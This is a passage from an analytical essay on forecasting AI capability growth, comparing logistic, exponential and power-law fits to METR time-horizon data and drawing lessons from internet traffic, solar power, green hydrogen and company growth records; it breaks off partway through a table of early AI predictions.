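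Modis's remedy is to fit the curve several times, giving different weights to different points, and keep the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. The highest ceiling usually comes from giving recent points more weight. Even with this correction, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis considered this bad luck, since the error was within the expected range, but it was in the same direction as the bias toward low ceilings.

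Modis also holds that, to justify a logistic curve, a forecaster needs a good fit and should be able to identify something that multiplies and a limited resource for which it competes. AI subscriptions meet this condition fairly well, because the number of possible customers is finite. It is much less clear what the length of a task competes for.

### The logistic curve fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fits a logistic curve to the METR time horizons of 15 models, each the best available when it came out, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The estimated inflection point is 6 June 2025. Models released around that date had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes, and a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this one levels off at about three and a half hours.

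They also proposed a more complicated model, in which AI progress comes from two technologies with separate limits. One is the base model, which improves with more training data and larger size. The other is reasoning, a type of training that teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. In simplified notation, their model is

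horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each technology contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When both terms follow logistic curves, the estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth from base models was slowing as growth from reasoning sped up, and the two S-shaped curves together looked like one exponential. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning renews the growth.

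Ge and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about technologies whose logistic curves multiply together, each starting to flatten some time after the last. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one technology after another reaches its limit, and finally stops growing. The growth rate in this idealised version can only fall, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened since 2023. Growth can speed up in the model they fitted to the data, because its reasoning term is added to one and so makes little difference until it becomes large. The theorem therefore describes a simpler process than the one they need to explain the data.

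#### Why the fits disagree

Ge and colleagues compared their curves with METR's by calculating how far each was from the measured horizons. They reported the mean squared error, whose square root gives the typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, each logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
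| Two components, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, each exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The table's comparison, which strongly favours the single logistic over the exponential, is not a fair one, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the single logistic to minimise the error that the table reports, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-component models were fitted to success and failure on individual tasks. The last row shows how much the choice of target matters. The model with two exponential components has a mean squared error more than eight times that of METR's single exponential, even though it includes the single exponential as a special case and could never fit worse if both were fitted to the same target.

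Measuring a curve's errors in raw minutes gives the models very different weights from measuring them on a logarithmic scale. In METR's original data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes. Suppose a curve is 10% too high for the newer model and double the correct value for the older one. The errors are 17 minutes and 5.4 minutes, so the newer model's squared error is about ten times as large. On a logarithmic scale, where only proportions matter, the older model's squared error is about 50 times as large. A fit to raw minutes therefore depends mostly on the last year or so of data, and it can be off by a large multiple for the early models with little effect on the total error.

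The logarithmic fit suits the measurement errors better than the raw fit does, though one could defend the raw fit on the grounds that recent models are the most informative about a slowdown. METR's 95% confidence interval was 81 to 411 minutes for the newer model and 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the older one, an error of about a factor of two in either direction for both. When errors are proportional like this, a least-squares fit should normally use logarithms. A curve that passes within five minutes of most points also follows the data much more closely than such uncertain measurements can justify.

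#### What happened next

METR's estimates for two Claude models exceed the ceiling of three and a half hours. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. That is more than an hour above the ceiling, although the confidence interval was wide enough to include it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, with an interval that began at 5.3 hours. METR measured that model on the revised tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the original ones. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about five and a half hours, just inside the lower end of the interval.

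The raw results support this without curve fitting. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. A simple extension of the exponential also gave too low a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra used the long-run trend, adjusted for a faster recent pace, to forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

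Changes in task difficulty do not easily explain the continued growth either. Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons rise especially easily between two and 30 minutes, so part of the fast growth in 2024 may have come from models crossing that range. If so, growth should have slowed once models passed it. Yet on METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is a doubling time of under four months, although comparing two models is too noisy to give a precise rate.

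The two-component model is harder to test because its predictions matched METR's trend until the middle of 2026. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's November update, which counts against the model. But a defender could say that another breakthrough must have occurred. Unless the defender can say in advance what would count as a breakthrough, continued growth could never refute the model.

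When marketers asked Modis whether a logistic forecast would still hold if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he would ask how often that had happened during the years covered by the data. If the answer was "many times", the forecast already allowed for more such launches. Reasoning arrived during the years that METR's chart covers, as did several earlier improvements in training. Anyone who forecasts no more of them is therefore predicting a change in how AI develops, and needs separate evidence for it. Ge and colleagues agree that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another breakthrough is coming.

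Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they accepted that the growth could well continue. A later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a more confident title but repeats this aim and calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts. Their modest point still holds because the data available in 2025 could not rule out an approaching plateau. Their stronger claim, that the data did not support exponential growth even in the short term, has held up poorly.

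The blogger Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must eventually level off but objects that this need not happen at the moment someone analyses the data. He compares the Pennsylvania fit with official forecasts that repeatedly predicted an end to rapid growth in solar power. He also compares it with United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which predicted year after year that the decline would slow, while the rates kept falling.

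These are good examples of plateaus predicted too early, but Alexander chose them because the forecasts were wrong, so they do not show how often such predictions are right. Alexander's example of airspeed records is closer to what Ge and colleagues had in mind. Propellers gave way to turbojets and later to ramjets, and each new type of engine kept the record rising after the last had reached its limit. Then the record stopped rising at around 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

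### Growth that slows without a ceiling

Growth can also slow for years without approaching any limit, as it does under a power law, where each doubling takes longer than the last. A quantity that grows as the square of its age takes about five months to double from age one, but almost three years to double from age seven.

Jin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems*, looked for this pattern in the early growth of 885 mobile handsets, 126 car models, 2,672 smartphone apps and 6,399 scientific fields. They compared how well a power law and an exponential-type curve (pure exponential or logistic) described each one, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The power law did better for 98.6% of handsets, 83.5% of cars, 79.6% of apps and 74.1% of fields. To check that the method was not biased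 against exponentials, they also applied it to 168 influenza outbreaks in the United States, where theory predicts exponential early growth, and exponentials did better.

However, a power law can fit better than an exponential without fitting well. When Jin and colleagues counted only the cases that a power law matched very closely, with an R² above 0.99, the shares fell to between 27% and 38%. It is fair to conclude that most of these products and fields did not grow exponentially at first, and that a substantial minority followed a power law closely.

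The choice of measure may also have made the power law fit better. For handsets and cars, Jin and colleagues counted cumulative sales. A phone that sells 1,000 units every day has cumulative sales proportional to its age, which is a power law with an exponent of one. Modis likewise found that the forecast for Microsoft's revenue depended heavily on whether one fitted quarterly or cumulative figures. But Jin and colleagues counted daily downloads for the apps, and a power law still fitted most of them better, so the choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation.

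Jin and colleagues explain the pattern by the way people replace one product with another. From the records of 3.6 million mobile phone users, they found that people switch to a handset in proportion to how many others already use it. On its own, this would produce exponential growth. But new rivals appear at a steady rate, so a handset's chance of standing out falls in inverse proportion to its age. If N is the number of users and t is the handset's age, early growth follows

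dN/dt = ηN / t

where η measures how attractive the handset is compared with those it replaces. The solution is N proportional to t^η, a power law.

This mechanism fits a single chatbot better than it fits AI as a whole, because users can switch between chatbots but the field has no equally close substitute. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about eightfold between 2023 and October 2025. Eleven months later, OpenAI's total for all its products was only about 50% higher than ChatGPT's October figure. Either a power law or a logistic curve would produce that kind of slowdown, and three numbers are too few to distinguish them. The time horizon, by contrast, has been doubling more quickly. A forecaster should therefore not assume that adoption and capability follow the same curve, even when both have grown quickly.

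### Forecasting from the length of the record

When the evidence isn't enough to determine the shape of the curve, forecasters can still check how well past trends predicted the future and how long they tended to last. Neither method requires a theory of what drives the growth, but both rely on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

#### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simplest kind of extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

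yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random fluctuation. To make a forecast, a forecaster estimates μ from past data and continues from the latest value at that rate. A bad year therefore raises the forecast for every later year, whereas an ordinary trend line fitted through all the points assumes that the cost will tend to return to the line.

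If the forecaster has m years of past changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the forecast error grows roughly as

τ + τ²/m

The unit is the variance of a single year's fluctuation. The first term comes from new fluctuations, which accumulate each year. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, since a small error in μ repeats every year and its square grows with τ². For a seven-year record, about as long as METR's, the formula gives:

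| Years ahead | τ + τ²/7 | Typical error compared with one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 8.6 | 2.7 times |
| 7 | 14 | 3.5 times |
| 10 | 24.3 | 4.6 times |

The two terms are equal at a forecast horizon of seven years. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true growth rate. The full formula also multiplies every value by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.5 for seven years of data, because the forecaster has to estimate the size of the fluctuations too.

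Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from each past date, using only the data available then. They based each forecast on five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they adjusted for this, the predicted and actual errors agreed well.

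Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for seven years. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies improving at that pace typically fluctuated by about 0.8 of a doubling from year to year. Seven years ahead, the central forecast is seven more doublings, or 128-fold growth, but the typical error is about five doublings in either direction, so either fourfold or 4,000-fold growth would be unsurprising. Further growth is still more likely than not, but a forecast that depends on exactly 128-fold growth deserves little confidence. The range would be narrower for a quantity with steadier growth.

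The method assumes that progress will continue at its past average rate. It includes no ceiling, so it can represent a slowdown only as random variation. Farmer and Lafond's tests included technologies whose trends changed abruptly, and they found that such breaks were not common or large enough to ruin the forecasts. However, they also found evidence that progress was slightly slower than predicted, but only for forecasts of more than 11 years.

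There are two reasons to expect less accurate forecasts for AI. First, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over the whole period, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the middle of a trend cannot know which group the technology will end up in. Second, they tested only costs, and the fastest decline, in DNA sequencing, was by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given AI test score falls by a factor of 13 each year, far outside the range they tested.

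Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts based on records of four, eight, 12 and 16 years, and the longer records gave better forecasts. This suggests that forecasters should give considerable weight to METR's seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025, even though the trend since 2024 is more than twice as fast. Relying on the recent trend would require evidence from outside the curve, such as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

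#### How long trends last

Farmer and Lafond's method gives a range of outcomes if the old average rate continues, while the Lindy rule estimates the chance that the trend itself will end. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the rule to signals from possible alien technologies, describes it as the observation that a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its current age. Alexander uses the rule as the default for a trend that nobody understands.

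Suppose we encounter a trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted t years and will last another y, we have arrived after a fraction t/(t + y) of its life. A random arrival is equally likely to fall at any fraction, so the chance that the trend ends within the next y years is

y / (t + y)

Alexander dates the present era of AI growth from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%. The chance rises to 50% within seven years and 75% within 21 years.

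The median time for which such a trend should continue is another seven years, although Alexander writes that it should last that long "on average". The mean is infinite because very long durations are likely enough to push it up without limit. The rule gives a 10% chance that the trend lasts more than 63 further years and a 1% chance that it lasts more than 693. The probability density falls as the inverse square of the lifetime, and *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) notes that the mean diverges whenever the exponent is two or less.

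The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. If the faster growth in the time horizon since the start of 2024 counts as a separate trend, that trend was about 2.4 years old when Alexander wrote and had a 45% chance of ending within two years. Under Alexander's rule, a trend ends when it changes shape, so a shift to faster growth counts as an end, just as a plateau does. Some of the 22% therefore covers futures in which AI improves even more quickly.

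The rule also assumes that we know nothing else about how long the trend should last and that we are not asking at a special moment. Neither assumption is quite true of AI. People are asking about its growth now because that growth has become remarkable, and they know something about what drives it. Alexander admits he doesn't know what it would mean for the lifetimes of AI trends to follow the required distribution.

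*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* also describes lifetimes for which the rule fails. If the chance of ending is the same every year, a long history gives no reason to expect a longer future. If that chance rises with age, an old trend is closer to its end than a young one. AI growth could well fit this second case, because each doubling has so far required more chips and money, which become harder to find as the amounts grow. Better methods, some of them found by AI systems, could offset this.

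Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level should explain either what will stop it or why the Lindy rule does not apply. This is reasonable, but the same burden of proof falls on advocates who extrapolate a long way. With a doubling time of seven months, three more doublings take 21 months, and under the rule the seven-year trend has an 80% chance of lasting that long. Ten doublings take almost six years, which lowers the chance to about 55%. An advocate who is much more confident than that about ten doublings needs to know something about chips, money or research methods that the curve does not show.

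## How earlier fast-growing technologies turned out

Internet traffic, solar power and green hydrogen also grew quickly when they were new, and for each we can compare records of what people expected with measurements of what companies delivered. The internet industry exaggerated its growth enormously, the best-known projections for solar power were far too low for years, and hydrogen companies announced much more than they built.

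### Internet traffic and the telecom bubble

In the late 1990s, executives, officials and journalists often said that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. In *Internet traffic growth*, a presentation from around 2000, Andrew Odlyzko of the telephone company AT&T compared this claim with recorded traffic. Traffic on the internet's main long-distance links grew by about 100% a year from 1990 to 1994, about 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, and about 100% a year again from 1997 to 2000. Growth of 1,000% is an elevenfold increase, or a doubling roughly every 105 days, so the claim was close to the truth in 1995 and 1996. People kept repeating it for another four years, when traffic was doubling only about once a year.

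Over four years, traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold. A company that planned for the higher figure would have built about 1,500 times the capacity it needed. At the true rate of one doubling a year, traffic would have taken almost 15 years to grow 25,000-fold.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic by about 17 million. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have had to average 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most people at the time had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

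Good data on internet traffic were scarce, though. The US National Science Foundation funded and measured the main network until the end of 1994. The companies that took over would not release their traffic figures, according to CAIDA, a research group that studies the internet. Even where figures existed, people could ignore them. In March 2000, the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so", but the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

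#### How one company's figure became everyone's

The claim seems to have started with UUNet, one of the largest network operators, and to have changed meaning as it spread. *off-topic* (Coluccio, 2010), a post to a mailing list for network operators, reproduces a message in which Odlyzko listed the relevant documents. In April 1998, a US Department of Commerce report cited a UUNet estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The department took this from a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed it to UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. But in a talk at Stanford in May 2000, O'Dell said that the capacity of UUNet's own network doubled every four months. At the end of that year, he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold.

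Capacity can grow much faster than traffic, because a company can build links long before anyone fills them. UUNet was also taking customers from its rivals, so even its own traffic would have been a poor guide to traffic on other networks. In another message on the mailing list, Odlyzko described a 1998 conference session at which Bob Lucky, an industry insider, asked the UUNet executive John Sidgmore about traffic. Sidgmore answered about capacity, and apparently neither noticed the difference. Jessica Yu, who took part in the mailing-list discussion, remembered the original claim as being about UUNet's traffic, so its exact origin is still uncertain.

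Odlyzko asked network operators for their memories of the period and found that experienced staff at large companies had stopped believing the claim by the late 1990s but kept quiet. They doubted that even UUNet's capacity was growing that fast. Some didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and others found the claim useful when they needed money for equipment. AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded its staff that the true figure was about twofold, and many of them seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining market share, but the story that it was losing share had helped the unit get a bigger budget.

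This supports the weak form of the overpromising objection, that promoters' claims are not evidence either way. Widespread repetition of the figure added almost no evidence for it, because most people who repeated it had got it, directly or indirectly, from the same company. It could spread without many of them lying, because many people gained from the claim and hardly anyone gained from checking it.

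#### What the mistake cost

TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) cites Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary telecoms networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere. WorldCom, which owned UUNet, and its rival Global Crossing both went bankrupt. The traffic claim was only one cause of the bubble, but it gave investors a reason to think no amount of capacity would be too much.

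A forecaster at the end of 1996 could have done much better with the data then available. Internet traffic had grown by an average of slightly more than threefold a year over the seven years from 1990. Extrapolating that average gives growth of about 110-fold over the next four years, which is seven times too high but far closer than 25,000-fold. This is a reason for caution about extrapolating the faster trend in METR's time horizons since 2024. The comparison has limits, because an equipment shortage contributed to the 1997 slowdown in traffic growth, and AI may not face a similar shortage.

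Even so, the internet transformed the economy. Within two decades, people were using it to shop, bank, work and watch films, and most people now use AI through it. Even the true growth rate was extraordinary. By comparison, Odlyzko noted that traffic on traditional telephone networks was growing by about 10% a year and mobile traffic by 30% to 40%. Someone who dismissed the internet in 2000 because the industry's figures were false would have misjudged its impact. The exact growth rate mattered a great deal to anyone buying telecoms shares or laying cable, but it had much less bearing on whether the internet would be important.

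### Solar power and the plateau that kept moving

Official forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. In its 2010 annual energy outlook, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, expected the world to have 294 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world had passed that level by 2016, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*.

Each new outlook started from the latest, higher figure, but as *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out, the IEA hardly changed the trend that followed. It expected yearly additions, the capacity installed in a year, to stay roughly flat. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* gives the averages for the 2015 and 2016 outlooks, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes the 2018 one, and pv magazine later reported the figure for 2025:

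| Year of outlook | Expected solar additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Average of 34 GW a year to 2040 | 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2016 | Average of 47 GW a year to 2040 | 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 | Steady decline to 2035 | 553 GW in 2024 |
| 2025 | Average of 540 GW a year to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

The world added 1,158 GW of solar capacity in 2024 and 2025, more than the 1,066 GW that the 2015 outlook forecast for total world capacity in 2040. The two-year total combines the figures in PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows* and pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

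The IEA stresses that its long-range outlooks are scenarios, not forecasts, according to Carbon Brief. They depend on assumptions about policy, and governments often did more for solar than the IEA had assumed. That is a fair defence of the outlooks, but the IEA's five-year forecasts of renewable power were also too low. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) reports that after a record 153 GW of additions in 2015, the IEA forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Solar and wind additions alone reached almost 150 GW in 2017. Commercial forecasters did little better. In 2019, Wood Mackenzie expected solar additions to peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

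#### Why the IEA rejected the exponential

The IEA had considered extrapolating this growth but decided against it. In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, it calculated that annual solar additions had grown by 27% a year over the previous five years and would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030 if they continued at that rate. That was more than six times the capacity of all the power plants built worldwide in 2015. The combined policy goals of China, India, Japan, the United States and the European Union required only about 70 GW of solar a year. The IEA also argued that falling costs do not guarantee growth, since onshore wind had become cheaper while its annual additions fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017.

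These arguments were sensible, but the extrapolation was more accurate. Growth of 27% a year from the 97 GW added in 2017 gives 517 GW in 2024 and 656 GW in 2025, within 9% of the actual additions in both years. The IEA had treated policy goals as a limit, but governments raised them as panels became cheaper. China raised its 2020 solar target from 1.8 GW in 2008 to 105 GW by the end of 2016. Evans quotes the energy researcher Christian Breyer, who thought the IEA also overestimated the cost of building solar plants by 20% to 30%. Wind additions recovered as well, reaching 159 GW on land and at sea in 2025.

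Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated solar power, using its average growth of 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. On that trend, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027, which implies around 10% in 2025. In 2025 it actually supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity, which is only part of the world's energy. They meant only to show that a significant contribution was achievable, and they warned that production deviates from exponential growth more often than costs do. The long record gave the better forecast for internet traffic, but the recent, slower rate gave the better one for solar power. The lower of the two rates was closer to the truth in both cases, but two cases are not enough to make a rule.

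The IEA is again forecasting a plateau. Its November 2026 forecast, reported in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026), comes to about 600 GW a year from 2026 to 2031, almost exactly the 2025 level. The IEA has repeatedly predicted plateaus too early, which is a reason to give this forecast less weight, but that record doesn't show that exponential growth will continue. Solar additions grew by only 9% in 2025, and Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports that additions of renewable power as a whole are falling this year.

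#### A proposed limit at 1% of world energy

In 2009, Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, two researchers at the oil company Shell, proposed in *Nature* that energy technologies normally grow exponentially at first and then linearly. As Shell's *Growing pains* (2009) explains, they looked at the fastest deployments in history. A successful technology took around 30 years to get from its first pilot plants to about 1% of the world's energy supply, growing by an average of 26% a year, or about a thousandfold in total. After that, it grew by roughly the same amount each year until it reached its final share of the market.

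The climate researcher Glen Peters objected that data covering a longer period do not show this. In comments that Shell later quoted and answered, he argued that old energy technologies other than nuclear power are still growing exponentially, but more slowly because they crowd one another out. In his view, nothing special happens at 1%, and renewables could grow exponentially for longer if they displaced fossil fuels instead of adding to them.

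The two descriptions are more similar than they sound. A quantity that grows by 2% a year rises from 100 to 149 in 20 years. After 10 years it is at 122, while a straight line between the same endpoints would be at 124. Few data sets are accurate enough to distinguish the two. Kramer and Haigh agree with Peters that growth slows considerably once a technology becomes large, and this slowdown matters most to a forecaster.

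Shell's reply to Peters gives a mechanism for the slowdown. If the world's stock of solar panels grows by 26% a year, factories must produce about a fifth of the stock every year. If solar then met all demand, replacing panels that last 35 years and keeping up with demand growth of 1% a year would take less than 4% of the stock annually, so about four-fifths of the factories would have nothing to make. Investors who foresee this will stop building factories well before then, and growth will become linear. This is a good reason to doubt that exponential growth would continue up to a ceiling, but it doesn't explain why growth should become linear at 1%.

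Solar power now offers a test of Kramer and Haigh's law. It produced about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than twice its 2022 output. That was roughly 1.6% of world energy demand, counting only the energy in the electricity itself. Solar therefore passed 1% in 2023 or 2024, just before its additions slowed. This fits the law well, though a single slow year is weak evidence. Even if the law holds for energy, it would apply to AI mainly through chips and data centres. AI chips also become obsolete much sooner than solar panels, so replacements would take up a larger share of factory output.

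### Green hydrogen and the gap between announcing and building

Companies make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity in machines called electrolysers. Many governments want it for steelmaking, shipping and other uses that are hard to run on electricity directly. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects announced for 2023. By 2021, companies had announced 4.3 GW of electrolyser capacity for 2023. They reduced that to 2.6 GW in 2022 and 1 GW in 2023, and only 0.3 GW was working on schedule, or 7% of the capacity announced by 2021.

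Even 7% overstates how well the early announcements did. Companies opened almost none of the capacity they had announced by 2021 on time, and most of the capacity they completed came from projects announced later. The corresponding figure for 2022 was 6%. Even when companies had already financed or begun building 2023 capacity in 2022, they finished only 8% of it on schedule. More recently, IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation* reported that companies had delivered 4% on time, or 0.5 GW of the 12.5 GW they had announced a year earlier.

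While companies were missing these dates, they kept announcing more capacity for later years. The total planned for 2030 rose from 161 GW to 422 GW in three years, but 97% of it was still at the concept or feasibility-study stage.

But hydrogen capacity has also been growing exponentially. IT:U puts the growth at more than 50% a year over five years, or more than sevenfold. An industry can grow quickly and still break its promises, so neither is evidence against the other. About 0.9 GW was operating in 2023. At 50% growth a year, that would become about 16 GW by 2030, an impressive increase but only 4% of what companies have announced.

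Odenweller and Ueckerdt attribute the failures to rising electrolyser costs, a lack of customers willing to commit to buying hydrogen, and slow government support. The pandemic, Europe's energy crisis and higher interest rates may also have contributed, so later years could be better. They also contrast hydrogen with solar and wind power, where projects have failed far less often. A solar farm uses thousands of identical factory-made panels, while much of a hydrogen plant has to be designed for its site, and large custom projects usually run late and over budget. AI chips are mass-produced like solar panels, but a large data centre with its own power supply is closer to a hydrogen plant.

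### How long companies keep growing fast

Many forecasts of AI's growth rely on the revenue of a few companies, and there is better evidence about companies than about whole technologies. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, followed American listed companies from 1951 to 1998. They compared how many had above-median growth for several years in a row with how many would do so by chance. If each year were a coin toss, half the companies would have above-median growth for one year, a quarter for two years in a row and 3.1% for five.

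| Years in a row above the median | By chance | Sales | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Fast sales growth tends to continue. Of the companies whose sales growth had beaten the median in each of three years, 22.8% did so in each of the next three, nearly twice as many as expected by chance. For profits, the figure was exactly the 12.5% expected by chance. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to competition. A company can keep raising sales by cutting prices or entering new markets, but rivals soon compete away unusual profits. Technology and pharmaceutical companies did slightly better than others, though only 4.1% of them had five straight years of above-median profit growth.

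The true odds are probably worse than the table suggests, because it counts only companies that survived the whole period. Companies that disappeared between the sixth and tenth years had fewer long runs of growth even while they existed. Investors and analysts tended to expect far better results. At the end of 1999, companies priced at 100 times their forecast earnings or more made up about 12% of the American stock market's value. On fairly cautious assumptions, such a company needed its earnings to grow by about 29% a year for ten years, which only about one company in 20 had managed in the past.

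These results give some reason to expect AI companies' revenue to keep growing faster than other companies' revenue, but almost no reason to expect the same of their profits. The study has hardly any cases comparable to Anthropic, whose revenue grew almost sevenfold a year from 2023 to 2026. Only about 2% of companies in the study increased their sales by more than 40% a year over five years. Results for individual companies are also a limited guide to a whole field, because a company can fail while its field succeeds. For example, internet traffic kept growing after WorldCom collapsed, because other companies took over its customers and cables.

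### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. An advocate can compare AI with solar power, as Scott Alexander did, and conclude that sceptics always expect a plateau too soon. A critic can choose green hydrogen and conclude that announcements mean very little, or choose cases more closely related to AI, such as driverless cars and earlier AI booms. Each comparison is reasonable, but each side will usually consider its own precedents more relevant.

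The lesson of a precedent depends on what it is used to predict. The internet had a large impact, but its industry's growth figures proved unreliable. Investing in it was a bad bet in 1999 and, for many companies, a very good one ten years later. A critic who cites the telecom bubble to argue against AI's promised data centres and an advocate who cites the internet to argue that AI will have a large impact could therefore both be using the same history correctly.

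Memory also biases the choice. People remember the internet because it succeeded, and few could name the technologies that grew quickly for five years and then stalled. Chan and colleagues could estimate how much the missing companies affected their results because stock exchanges keep records of companies that fail. There is no comparable register for technologies. Farmer and Lafond's original collection is a partial substitute, since it included some technologies that had not become significantly cheaper, but it covers only technologies that somebody thought worth tracking for years.

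The same difficulty affects the hype cycle, an idea promoted by the consultancy Gartner. It holds that excitement about a new technology rises to a peak, collapses into disappointment and then recovers as people find practical uses for it. The curve shows a typical path for technologies that recover, but not how likely a technology is to recover, so it doesn't support the assumption some advocates make that disappointment is a normal stage on the way to success. To estimate that likelihood, a researcher would have to list technologies during their period of disappointment, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and then follow all of them. The internet would count as a recovery and green hydrogen as undecided. Counting only famous cases would make recovery look much too likely.

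The cases differed in cost and demand. The cost of solar panels fell by about two-thirds in the five years before the IEA wrote its article, while electrolysers for hydrogen became more expensive. Solar farms could sell their electricity through existing grids, but many hydrogen producers could not find customers. Governments subsidised both, so "paying demand" has to include government money, provided that it is actually spent. Falling costs and paying customers don't protect investors, however. During the telecom bubble, internet access had both, with millions of customers, and companies still built far more than those customers could use.

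By these standards AI looks more like solar power and the internet than like hydrogen. The price of a given level of performance has fallen very quickly, and customers already pay billions of dollars for AI. This comparison deserves only limited weight, because it is easy to find differences between three cases once their outcomes are known.

Figures for what companies had delivered were more reliable than figures for what they had announced. Installed solar panels were a far better guide to the future than any official outlook, while hydrogen announcements were more than ten times too high. Measured internet traffic was also a reliable guide, while a company's account of its own capacity was misleading. For AI, the equivalent figures are chips delivered, revenue received and tasks completed in independent tests. Planned data centres and promised release dates deserve the same caution as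 the hydrogen announcements until someone has checked how many are fulfilled.

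## Promised dates and resources compared with what was delivered

People in AI have made dated promises since the 1950s. A promise counts as met if the promised result came by the deadline, late if it came afterwards, and missed if it never came or the promoters gave up. Some promises are too vague to score because nobody said what would count as success. The score also depends on when someone checks, since a promise that looks missed after ten years may be fulfilled within forty and count as late.

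### Early predictions and the loss of funding

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made four predictions in an address on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They expected each to come true within ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Late by almost 30 years |
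| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program solved the Robbins problem in 1996 | Late by about 29 years |
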